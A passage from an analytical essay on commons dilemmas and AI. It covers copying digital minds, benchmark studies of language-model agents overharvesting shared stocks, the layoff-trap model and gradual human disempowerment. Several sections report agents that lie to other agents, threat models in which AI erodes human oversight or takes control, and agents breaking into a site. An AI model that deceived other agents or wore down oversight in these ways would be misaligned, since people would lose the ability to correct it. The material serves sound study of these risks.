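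### Copies that earn only their keep

Hardin's argument that a welfare state would lead parents to have too many children seems to fit software better than it fits families. The owner of a program can copy it in moments and may have no reason to stop at one or two copies.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that competition among uploads would drive their wages down to the cost of running them. An upload is a program that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. As long as an upload earns more than it costs to run, someone gains by making another, and each copy lowers wages by competing for the same work. This would happen even if most uploads refused to multiply, because copies of the few who were willing would fill the market. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society that works this way.

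In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom extended the argument to digital minds in general and linked it to Malthus. He argued that for most of history, human populations grew until people had barely enough to live on. Incomes rose well above that level only because output began to grow faster than population. A population of digital minds that can double as fast as people can build hardware would soon catch up with output again.

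The pasture model shows what is missing from this comparison. Let each of X copies earn 12 − X and cost 2 to run. A sole owner would make 5 copies, each earning 7, for a surplus of 25. With unrestricted copying the number rises to 10, each earns 2, and the copies' owners have no surplus left. On a pasture this would be a pure loss, since animals earn less only because there is less grass. But copies earn less because their customers pay less. If the 12 − X is what customers are willing to pay for the last copy's work, the totals are:

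| | Surplus for the copies' owners | Gain to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 copies | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 copies | 0 | 50 | 50 |

So the surplus has gone to the customers, and the total is higher than before. If hardware is scarce, much of it goes to the hardware's owners instead. With only enough chips for 5 copies, competing firms would bid up chip rents until running a copy cost 7, and the chip owners would collect the 25.

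Free copying can still be very bad for people who depend on wages. If a person needs 5 to live and a copy costs 2 to run, a wage of 2 will support the copy but not the person. Hanson expects people who own shares or land to do well in such an economy, but this doesn't help people who own neither. Bostrom also worries about the copies themselves. Competition might favour minds without leisure or joy, and he imagines a society with great achievements but no conscious beings left to enjoy them.

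The argument assumes that nobody can restrict copying and that the demand for work doesn't keep pace with the supply of copies. A company can restrict copying by keeping its model secret, and will if it has no close competitor, so the surplus disappears only when several developers offer nearly equivalent models or a good model is free to download. Bostrom notes that a government strong enough to limit copying could also prevent the outcome. Its limits would have to apply in every country with enough hardware, though, since copies made elsewhere could do the same work.

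A public benefit paid to every digital mind matches Hardin's argument most closely, because the copies would share a common pool. If a state paid each mind a basic income of 10 and a copy cost 2 to run, each new copy would bring in a net 8 without doing any work, and copying would continue until the fund was empty. Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss this problem, and the similar problem of giving every copy a vote, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020).

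### Five copies on a lake

Nobody has tested a society of digital minds, but several groups of researchers have given copies of a language model a shared stock to manage. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, the first widely used test of this kind. Five copies of one model fish for up to 12 rounds from a lake much like the one that five crews emptied in three months. The stock again doubles after each catch, up to a limit of 100 units. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), each copy privately names its catch, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 units. Between rounds, the copies see each other's catches and can talk. GovSim also applies the same arithmetic to a shared pasture and to a river that factories pollute.

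Most models failed, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Being able to talk helped a great deal, and so did a hint that Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. The hint gave the most that every agent could take without shrinking the resource, which is 10 units each when the lake is full. This saves the agent a calculation but doesn't reduce the temptation to overfish. The hint's success therefore suggests that many of the models had overfished because they hadn't worked out the consequences, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma understands the consequences and defects anyway.

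The models tested in GovSim are now more than two years old. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely confirmed that larger models did better and also tested newer reasoning models. Better models would have solved the problem by now if bad arithmetic were the only cause.

### A reserve that nobody needed to empty

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested newer models on a shared energy store. Four copies of a model each run a household that has spare electricity by day and a shortage at night. After using its own surplus, each household still needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, or 11 for the group. The shared reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and starts at 30, the level at which it renews itself fastest. The agents can draw on it, contribute to it or cut their own consumption. They can't talk to each other, and they don't know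 that the run lasts 24 rounds.

Only the speed of renewal changed across the main conditions. The table shows how far, on average, the reserve was below the level at which it renews fastest. Each figure comes from ten runs.

| Fastest possible renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
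| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it renewed fast enough to meet the households' needs, but ran it down when renewal fell slightly short. At the slowest renewal rate, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve, and over 90 percent of the shortages came in the second half of the run. The initial gap between need and renewal was only 1.83 kilowatt-hours, which the households could have closed by each using about 5 percent less at night.

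Self-interest alone doesn't explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish households would keep the reserve healthy if each valued the next round at 95 percent of the present one, because each would need the reserve later. At 90 percent they would drain it, much as the models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient players, but poor planning or a weak understanding of how the reserve renews would have the same effect. The prompt's instructions to each agent to keep its own power on and limit cutbacks may also have contributed. Asking for more reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5 to 10.2 percent but didn't help the other two models.

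### When one agent can take everything

The agents in these games all have equal rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent more power, adapting a laboratory experiment that Ostrom ran with James Cox and James Walker. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120. Ordinary players can take up to $30 a round. A boss can also take up to $30, but chooses after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also tells the others how large the pool is, and can lie.

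Each player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. A player that takes another $3 therefore gains 1 point and loses 0.75, while the other three lose 2.25 in total. The table shows the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
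| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate fell by 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king and 87.3 percent with a king who could lie.

An early seizure is bad for the king as well, so greed is a poor explanation for it. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 20 points a round and can still seize everything in the last round, for a total of 245 points. In the surviving runs that Borah shows in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly this, taking little until the final round. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96 percent of what was left and destroyed the pool in the first round.

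The models that failed in the game could often identify the better strategy when asked directly. In a separate quiz, all six models in the table scored between 92 and 96 percent on choosing between taking everything immediately and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. With five runs per condition, the individual percentages are rough, but the drop from equals to kings is too large and too common to be due to chance.

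### Laws that the agents write themselves

Ostrom's villagers did well partly because they could change their own rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave five agents a fishery like GovSim's and let them do the same. After each harvest, they could propose laws as short computer programs, preview the effects and vote. Laws that passed took effect automatically and could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, and any agent that ran out of both fish and savings was permanently eliminated.

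Eight models played five runs in each condition. A run counts as a success if the community lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the agents vote someone out.

| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch | Needed for five | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

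Laws seemed to help when there were plenty of fish, but the difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

In the poorest lake, a catch of 28 could feed four agents indefinitely, so the community could have survived by expelling one member early. The agents proposed many expulsions but rejected nearly all of them. Most proposals that named specific members would have removed at least two at once. A less harsh solution was to start the community with a treasury of 100 units. The shortfall is at most 7 units a round if the lake is in good condition, so the treasury could have covered it for the whole run. The success rate rose to 27.5 percent, but most communities still failed despite having enough resources to save everyone. Letting the models reason for longer produced the same success rate, though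 those communities survived by expelling members.

The votes depended heavily on how a law was presented. Rehm took one expulsion law and changed only a few details. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed, and 55 percent when the removal would come later and the preview showed no victim. Most of the agents who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had noticed it. In another test, agents in the poorest lake voted on a law that would remove themselves. With no added note, 34 percent voted for it. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and a sentence about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent.

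### Hundreds of agents

In all these studies, four or five agents share the stock. Willis and colleagues ran much larger groups by having each model write a strategy once, first in words and then as code, so that the simulation could run without further calls to the model. They instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write some strategies that favour the group and others that favour the agent itself.

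In the shared-stock game, a restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock each round and a greedy one takes the whole share. A full stock grows back completely if all the agents are restrained, but is gone after one round if they are all greedy. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with better results. The table shows where the population settled, with total welfare on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

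| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stock | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| Disaster unless half contribute | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |

Greed is harder to notice in a large group. One greedy agent among four takes an extra eighth of the stock, but one among 64 takes only an extra 1/128. Restraint is also more likely to spread when groups are small. If half the users are group-minded and groups form at random, one group of four in 16 will be entirely group-minded, and others may see its good results and copy its behavior. A group of 64 would practically never be entirely group-minded.

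Even when every agent was instructed to favour the group, groups of 64 using Gemini's strategies reached only half the possible welfare in the shared-stock game. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well at every group size. A user who asks for a considerate assistant may therefore get quite different behaviour depending on the model, and wouldn't find this out by watching a single assistant.

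### From simulated stocks to deployed agents

The success rates in these studies are very weak evidence of how often deployed systems will exhaust a resource. The researchers chose the goals. Telling agents to keep one household's lights on, or adding a sentence about duty, changes what they try to do, and a company's instructions would change it again. The stakes are also fictional, and a model that recognises a familiar classroom exercise may act differently than it would in a real purchasing decision. Most of the newer models were small, cheap versions, and every study except that of Willis and colleagues used groups made up of copies of a single model.

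Comparisons within a study are more informative, because one condition changes while the goals and the fictional scenario stay the same. They suggest that a model that manages a plentiful stock well may still drain a scarce one, and that giving a good answer about sustainability doesn't guarantee acting sustainably. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) falsely told agents that green energy would rebuild a shared natural stock, when it could only slow the loss. Agents depleted the stock less when they could see its current level, which people pumping from a real aquifer may not know.

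Whether deployed agents face a commons depends on who controls them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and open settings with no central authority, such as the public internet. Like a sole owner, an organisation that runs all the agents can set and enforce a quota for each one, and it bears the consequences itself if it sets the quotas badly.

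Nobody is in that position on the open internet. Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service that many people's assistants use at once. Each assistant gets more for its user by sending more requests, until the service slows down for everybody. The crawlers that overloaded the code-hosting sites had already done something similar without strategic reasoning. Their operators wanted text, the pages were free, and the trouble fell mainly on the people who ran the sites.

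## How competition could reduce human influence

Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to treat people tolerably well to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could weaken this dependence, as well as outbid people for land and energy. They argue that if AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, competition will reward whoever replaces people first, and institutions will have less reason to serve people they no longer need. People could lose their influence this way even if no AI system ever seized power.

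### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying, because firms need workers, pay them wages and then compete to give them what they want as customers. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 percent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this unplanned influence because no society has ever been without it.

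States depend on people in a similar way. Rulers who needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens, but even a dictator with oil needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order. Automation could weaken the dependence further than oil has by replacing them. Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other.

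Several pressures encourage replacing people with AI. A firm whose managers review every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. Employing a person involves payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. People and firms invest less in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes replacement more likely. States also fear falling behind other states. These pressures can exist even if no AI system has hostile goals and each does exactly what its owner asked.

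A remedy in one area can also weaken people in another. If a government supports everyone who has lost their wages, they come to depend on the state for income, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people will either live comfortably but direct a shrinking part of the economy or, in the harsher outcome, be unable to secure necessities.

### Moloch and the production web

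Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a similar argument in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so if all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution, which also costs each of the other 999 farmers $1.

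Alexander generalised from such cases that if competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, those who do will prosper and the rest will disappear. He thought this hadn't already destroyed everything people care about partly because competitors still have to please customers, employees and voters, but he expected technology to weaken that constraint. Kulveit and colleagues develop the same point in much more detail. Alexander's solution was a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition.

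In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how the process might unfold. In his story, companies adopt AI tools that do the work of managers. The most automated companies make deals faster and grow, and they increasingly trade with each other. Regulators and board members can't tell whether the activity is harmful. By the time people are sure that it is, they depend on these companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the land, water and air that people need to survive.

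Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose outcome hardly depends on who carries out each step. If one company refuses to automate its management, another does it instead. Making each AI system obey its owner therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent the outcome.

### Four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out as a formal game, but it works as a trap if four premises hold:

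1. Each actor gains by replacing people, or by cutting human oversight, whatever the others do.
2. All the actors would prefer joint restraint to the outcome in which everyone does this.
3. No agreement binds them.
4. Each round weakens the wages, votes and strikes with which people could later reverse course.

The first three describe a prisoner's dilemma played once. The fourth explains why people might not escape by waiting until the harm is obvious.

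Suppose a strike does enough damage to make firms bring people back only while workers still do at least 30 percent of the work. Suppose also that workers start to resist only when their share has fallen below half. If AI takes over 10 percent of the remaining work each year, their share falls below half in the seventh year and below 30 percent in the twelfth, which leaves five years in which they would resist and could succeed. If AI takes over 30 percent each year, they have only the second and third years. Faster automation gives people less time between noticing the problem and losing the power to fix it.

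### Seven firms that share their customers

Economists have analysed one version of the trap in detail. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Laid-off workers have less to spend, so if firms all cut staff, they reduce each other's sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask whether firms that foresee this would hold back from layoffs.

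This example scales up the values from one of their illustrations so that the wage is $100. Seven identical firms have 100 jobs each.

- Doing a job with AI costs $30, so replacing a worker saves $70.
- Fitting AI into the firm gets harder as it replaces more people. This costs almost nothing for the first job and rises steadily to $100 for the last.
- A laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage through new work or benefits, and so loses $70.
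- Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $35 in sales.
- The firms share total sales equally, so $5 of this loss falls on the firm that made the layoff and $30 on its rivals.

A firm gains $65 from each replacement before the cost of fitting in the AI, so it stops at 65 jobs, where that cost reaches $65. To maximise their joint profit, the firms would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 jobs each. The table compares one firm's profit with what it would earn if nobody automated.

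| | The other six each replace 35 | The other six each replace 65 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm replaces 35 | $612.50 | −$287.50 |
| The firm replaces 65 | $1,062.50 | $162.50 |

With these two choices, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing 65 people instead of 35 earns a firm $450 more whatever the others do, yet all seven would earn more if each replaced only 35. Workers' total income per firm, including what they recover after a layoff, also falls from $7,550 if every firm replaces 35 people to $5,450 if every firm replaces 65.

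In general, let s be the saving per job, ℓ the sales lost to the industry per layoff, N the number of firms and k the cost of fitting AI into the last job. Between the limits of 0 and 100 percent, each firm automates a share

(s − ℓ/N) / k

of its jobs. The share that maximises joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k, so the excess is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k.

A rival's choice appears nowhere in the first formula. Promises and better information about rivals therefore don't help, as they could in a stag hunt. The excess grows with the number of firms because each bears a smaller part of the sales it destroys:

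| Firms | Jobs replaced in each firm | Best for joint profit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Very many | nearly 70 | 35 | nearly 35 |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also conclude that better AI makes the problem worse, which is true if the AI produces more per job but not if it is only cheaper. If the cost of AI fell from $30 to $20, each firm would replace 75 people instead of 65, but the number that maximizes joint profit would also rise by ten, to 45, so the excess would stay at 30.

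More productive AI gives each firm another motive to replace people, because a firm that produces more than its rivals takes a larger share of total sales. When all the firms do this, their shares stay the same and prices fall. In the example, each firm would replace 78 people if AI produced 10 percent more than a person, and 97 if it produced 30 percent more. Joint profit would still be highest if each firm replaced 35. Customers do get more goods for their money, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they don't count this gain.

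### Which remedies work in the model

A remedy works in the model only if it changes what a firm gains by replacing one more person. The next table shows several remedies applied to the seven firms.

| Remedy | Jobs replaced in each firm | Best for joint profit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| A basic income for everyone | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| A tax on profits | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61 | 35 | 26 |
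| Retraining doubles the income that laid-off workers recover | 67 | 50 | 17 |
| A tax of $30 per replaced job | 35 | 35 | 0 |

A basic income raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount, whether or not it lays anyone off. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of a firm's profit whether it replaces 35 people or 65, so replacing 65 still pays more. Retraining makes each layoff less harmful to the industry, which raises the number of layoffs that is best for the industry. This brings that number closer to the actual number of layoffs without saving jobs.

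An agreement among only some of the firms achieves less than it appears to. If four of the seven maximise their joint profit, they cut back to 50 replacements each and gain $112.50 each, while the three outsiders gain $300 each without doing anything. A firm that left the agreement would earn $37.50 more than if it stayed, even though the remaining three would then cut back less.

The tax charges a firm $30 for each job it replaces, which is exactly what the replacement costs its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no other remedy they consider fully corrects the excess automation. But whether owners gain depends on who gets the money, as with the fee on a shared pasture. If the state returns the revenue to the firms in equal fixed sums, each firm ends up $612.50 better off than if nobody had automated. If the state instead gives the revenue to workers in fixed sums, and they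 spend half of it on the industry's products, each firm ends up only $87.50 better off. Each firm would gain $162.50 with no tax, so owners would have reason to oppose a tax whose revenue went to workers. The state would also have to find out which jobs AI had replaced, and firms might move abroad.

### What the layoff result depends on

The amount of excess automation depends on how much of their lost income laid-off workers recover and on who spends the money that firms save. If laid-off workers quickly found new jobs at the same pay, there would be no excess, and if the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that displaced workers often suffer large and lasting losses. They say layoffs are not yet large and fast enough for the effect to be visible. As evidence of it, they would look for profits that fall during mass layoffs,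 because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits.

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, the excess would fall only from 30 to 26. But the model also leaves out investment and central banks, which could make up for some of the lost sales. Owners who save their profits may fund new factories or data centres, whose builders earn wages, and a central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls.

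The trap also requires AI to be difficult to fit into a firm. Suppose the cost of fitting it into the last job fell from $100 to $35. The seven firms would then replace all their workers, which would also maximise their joint profit. The excess would be zero, but workers would be worse off. (If AI cost nothing to fit in, replacing everyone would be a dilemma for the firms only if the savings were less than the $35 in lost sales.) In this model, cheap AI that is easy to adopt eventually turns the firms' dilemma into a deadlock, in which they prefer joint automation to joint restraint.

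Restraint is better for the firms and the workers but worse for customers outside the industry. In the basic version, automation doesn't change how much the firms produce, so prices fall when less money is spent on their goods. Outside customers spend a fixed sum, so they get more when prices are lower. They get 84 percent of the goods if each firm replaces 65 people and 79 percent if each replaces 35, so restraint is comparable to price-fixing from their point of view.

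### Accepting work without checking it

People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs if they stop checking what AI gives them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five ways of using AI. At one end, people criticise its answers and accept only what they can justify themselves, and at the other, they accept its answers by default. People move between these habits depending on how much they trust the system, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Hila expects people who care mostly about output to settle into accepting answers by default, because fluent answers hide mistakes.

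Hila treats the choice between careful and careless use as a prisoner's dilemma, but assumes the order of the payoffs instead of deriving it. In an invented example of how that order could arise, ten analysts each write a report that all ten rely on. Checking a report takes its author three hours, while the errors in an unchecked report waste an hour of every analyst's time, including the author's. An author who skips the check therefore saves three hours and loses one. But each analyst loses ten hours if nobody checks, compared with the three hours each spends if everybody does.

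Habits of this kind may be hard to reverse. Once most people accept AI's work unchecked, the careful ones look slow, and people who have stopped checking may lose the ability to do it. Hila represents the payoff from delegating to AI as

P(n)/C + rn,

where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort and r is the benefit of working the same way as others. Above a certain n, quality falls because errors spread and fewer people can spot them. But delegating can remain attractive because it still takes little effort and fits in with what everyone else does.

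The formula gives only the payoff from delegating. Showing that people are trapped would also require the payoff if everyone checked. Falling quality alone doesn't show it, because people might reasonably accept somewhat worse reports in exchange for a lot of free time.

Hila also describes two better equilibria. A lasting minority of careful users may catch many of the errors, or institutions may require sources and audits and impose penalties. In a small team, where everyone wants the same good result, members may only need to talk to each other to agree on high standards. Hila offers no data on which of these outcomes is most likely.

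### When oversight pays for itself

The first premise fails if keeping people involved is profitable. Suppose a firm's AI makes 100 decisions a day and gets one wrong, which would cost the firm $1,000. An inspector who catches every error for $300 a day would save the firm a net $700 a day, so a firm that got rid of the inspector would fall behind. OpenAI's pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face suggests that poor control can be expensive for the company responsible.

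But if the AI improves to one error in a thousand decisions, the inspector saves the firm only $100 a day and costs $300, so the firm drops the inspection. Each remaining error may also harm other people. If an error costs them $4,000, the inspector still prevents $500 of harm a day, which is more than the inspector costs. The firm would again have a reason to keep the inspector if it had to pay for all the damage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which finds that motivating people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable.

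Human oversight may be worth its cost to a firm at first but not later, when people have become used to trusting the AI system. By then the system may also control more important decisions, and a rare error could do far more damage than the firm could pay for.

### When the people harmed are not the players

The second premise says that the actors themselves would prefer restraint. Owners may not. Suppose two firms can each keep their staff or replace them, and replacing them is the dominant strategy for both. The invented payoffs for the two joint outcomes are:

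| | Each owner | All workers together |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms keep their staff | 2 | 10 |
| Both firms replace their staff | 3 | 2 |

The owners are in what game theorists call a deadlock. Both prefer the outcome where neither holds back to the one where both do, so neither wants an agreement to hold back. The workers are badly hurt, but they aren't players in this game because they don't make the choice.

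This outcome can still be inefficient if the workers can pay the owners not to automate. The workers gain 8 if the firms keep their staff, and the owners lose 1 each, so a payment of 1.5 to each owner would leave everyone better off. But collecting the money from thousands of workers is a public goods problem, and workers who have already lost their wages have little to offer. If the owners gained more from automation than the workers lost, no payment would leave both groups better off.

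In the example of the seven firms, the case for restraint can depend heavily on fairness. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas separate the automation that reduces joint profit from the further automation that someone who values workers' income would also prevent. If only profit counts, the best number of replacements per firm is 35. If a dollar of workers' income counts for a quarter as much as a dollar of profit, the best number is 17.5, and if it counts for half as much or more, the best number is zero. These figures exaggerate the case for banning automation because they ignore the customers who benefit from lower prices. But anyone who gives workers nearly equal weight will object mainly because workers bear the loss, and that objection remains even if automation doesn't reduce the firms' joint profit.

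Governments can have similar preferences. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if a government can control them, don't take bribes, build up power of their own or refuse orders on principle. A ruler may welcome all of this, including no longer having to depend on citizens. If so, competition isn't forcing the ruler into an unwanted outcome, and citizens need some power over the ruler more than they need an agreement among rulers.

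The second premise could still be true in the long run if owners and rulers also lost control. Shareholders who let AI run a company may become unable to understand or change what it does. If they could foresee this, they would have a reason to regret the race. Kulveit and his co-authors disagree with one of their best-known critics mainly about whether this would happen if AI systems reliably did what people asked.

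### An AI representative for everyone

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, debated this question with several of the authors online. He argued that if developers can cheaply make AI systems that faithfully serve a particular person, some people will keep control. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, so they can ask their AI whether they would lose it under a proposed arrangement, and reject the arrangement if so. They need only selfishness and good advice to do this, not an agreement with their rivals. He thought most of the problem would disappear if everyone had an AI representative that helped them use the power they already had.

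The authors doubted that organisations facing competition would have time for such advice. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for people to think will fall behind. They also thought he overestimated how freely leaders can act even today. A chief executive who stops pursuing the company's growth loses the job, and an AI that works for the company may put the company's interests above those of anyone in it.

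One of the authors imagined two teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction, but adds that its people must stay in charge. The author predicted that Team A would survive and that its people would lose control of it. Greenblatt replied that Team B's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way and then let its people decide how to use the results, so the condition would put Team B at very little disadvantage.

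He also considered the case in which faithful AI takes extra work. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the leader wins everything. If B spends a month on safety, its chance of winning falls from one half to one third. If that work has an even chance of succeeding, B has a one in six chance of winning with its people in charge. This is a heavy loss, but B incurs it only once.

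The disagreement is largely about whether keeping people in charge sets a team back once or continually. A team that loses 10 percent of its resources once, and then grows as fast as its rival, stays at 90 percent of the rival's size. A team that falls behind by 1 percent every month is at 30 percent of its rival's size after ten years and 9 percent after twenty. Greenblatt's argument holds only if this loss happens once or is too small to matter. The other side expects new ways of gaining an advantage by giving up control to keep appearing. Neither side has measured the loss, which may differ between a software company and an army.

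The authors conceded that faithful AI might be enough. One said the question was whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter. AI diplomats might end an arms race that people couldn't, but they might also invent more elaborate threats or warn their clients against any compromise that could later weaken the clients' position.

Greenblatt claims only that some people will still be in control if the technical problem of making AI systems do what people want is solved. He thinks systems that don't do what people want are fairly likely to disempower everyone. He also accepts that power could become extremely unequal, and he worries about people using AI to seize it. His claim, if correct, would refute the prediction that everyone loses, but it gives little comfort to people who start with nothing.

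A representative can't bargain for more than its client's cooperation is worth to the other side. If a machine can do someone's job for $30, even a perfect negotiator can't get a firm to pay that person more than $30. If the machine's cost falls to $5, so does that limit. Representatives would be most useful to people who still have something besides their labor to bargain with, such as property or a vote. The representatives would also need to be about as capable as the AI systems working for companies and states, which can afford to run many more systems than a person can.

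Handing decisions to AI isn't always a loss, however. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that an AI system that shared their goals could give them more effective control over events. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice is more likely to get what they want than one who refuses it. But the patient can change doctors, while a society that could no longer take its decisions back would have to rely on the AI to share its goals permanently.

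### Living on shares and votes

The fourth premise overstates the danger if people can rely on property and votes once their labour is no longer needed. Suppose 100 people produce $10 million a year. They share $6 million equally as wages, and the remaining $4 million goes to the owners of capital. Ten of them own 90 percent of the capital, which is close to the share of US household stock holdings that the richest tenth of households own. Each of the other ninety gets $60,000 in wages and about $4,400 from capital.

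Now suppose AI doubles output, wages fall to zero and all $20 million goes to the owners of capital. The ninety get about $22,200 each, roughly a third of their old income. Without redistribution, output would have to reach almost six times its original level to restore that income. A 21 percent tax on the ten richest, paid out to the ninety, would be enough to restore it at the doubled output. Ownership alone therefore gives most people little protection, but a fairly modest tax could protect them well if they still had the power to impose it.

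People can keep political power without working. Most pensioners don't work, yet governments in rich democracies are careful not to offend them because they vote. Oil doesn't always weaken democracy either. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that voters may be able to keep strong institutions and a fair way of sharing the income if they set them up before the income arrives.

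Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might depend on AI to draft laws that no human understands, and owners who had become very rich could spend heavily to influence both politicians and voters. Votes also count only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result. Until now, a government that ignored an election has had to persuade large numbers of people to go along with it. A government with automated security forces would have to persuade far fewer, so ordinary voters could lose their main protection even if every adult could still vote.

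The third premise is weaker within a country than between countries. A parliament can bind every firm with a law on minimum wages or pensions, so obeying it doesn't put any firm at a disadvantage to domestic rivals. States have no authority above them that can bind them all in this way, so a country that accepts a disadvantage to keep people in charge can still fall behind one that doesn't.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they appear. In the strike example, people had five years to respond when automation was slow and two when it was fast. A parliament can pass a law within two years, but only if most voters have noticed the problem by then and those who gain from automation aren't yet powerful enough to block the law.

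## Agreements, verification and other ways out

A law that binds every firm works by changing what each one gains from racing. Other approaches leave the payoffs unchanged and change what the players know about each other, how long they expect to interact, or what commitments they can make.

| What changes | Proposals for AI | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Liability, taxes, legal limits, threats of sabotage | Someone can detect racing and make the racer pay |
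| Information | Inspections, evaluators inside companies, disclosure of internal models | Players would act on what they learned |
| Horizon | Regular talks, slower progress | Nobody is likely to win soon |
| Available strategies | Agreements that bind only if others join, programs that read each other | Nobody can back out secretly |

### Making racing less profitable

Liability makes a careless company pay for the harm it does to others. A company that had to pay for all of that harm would treat it like any other cost, but no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can save $5 billion by skipping a safety test, and skipping it adds a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that does $20 trillion of harm. The test would prevent $20 billion of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1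 billion, and it skips the test.

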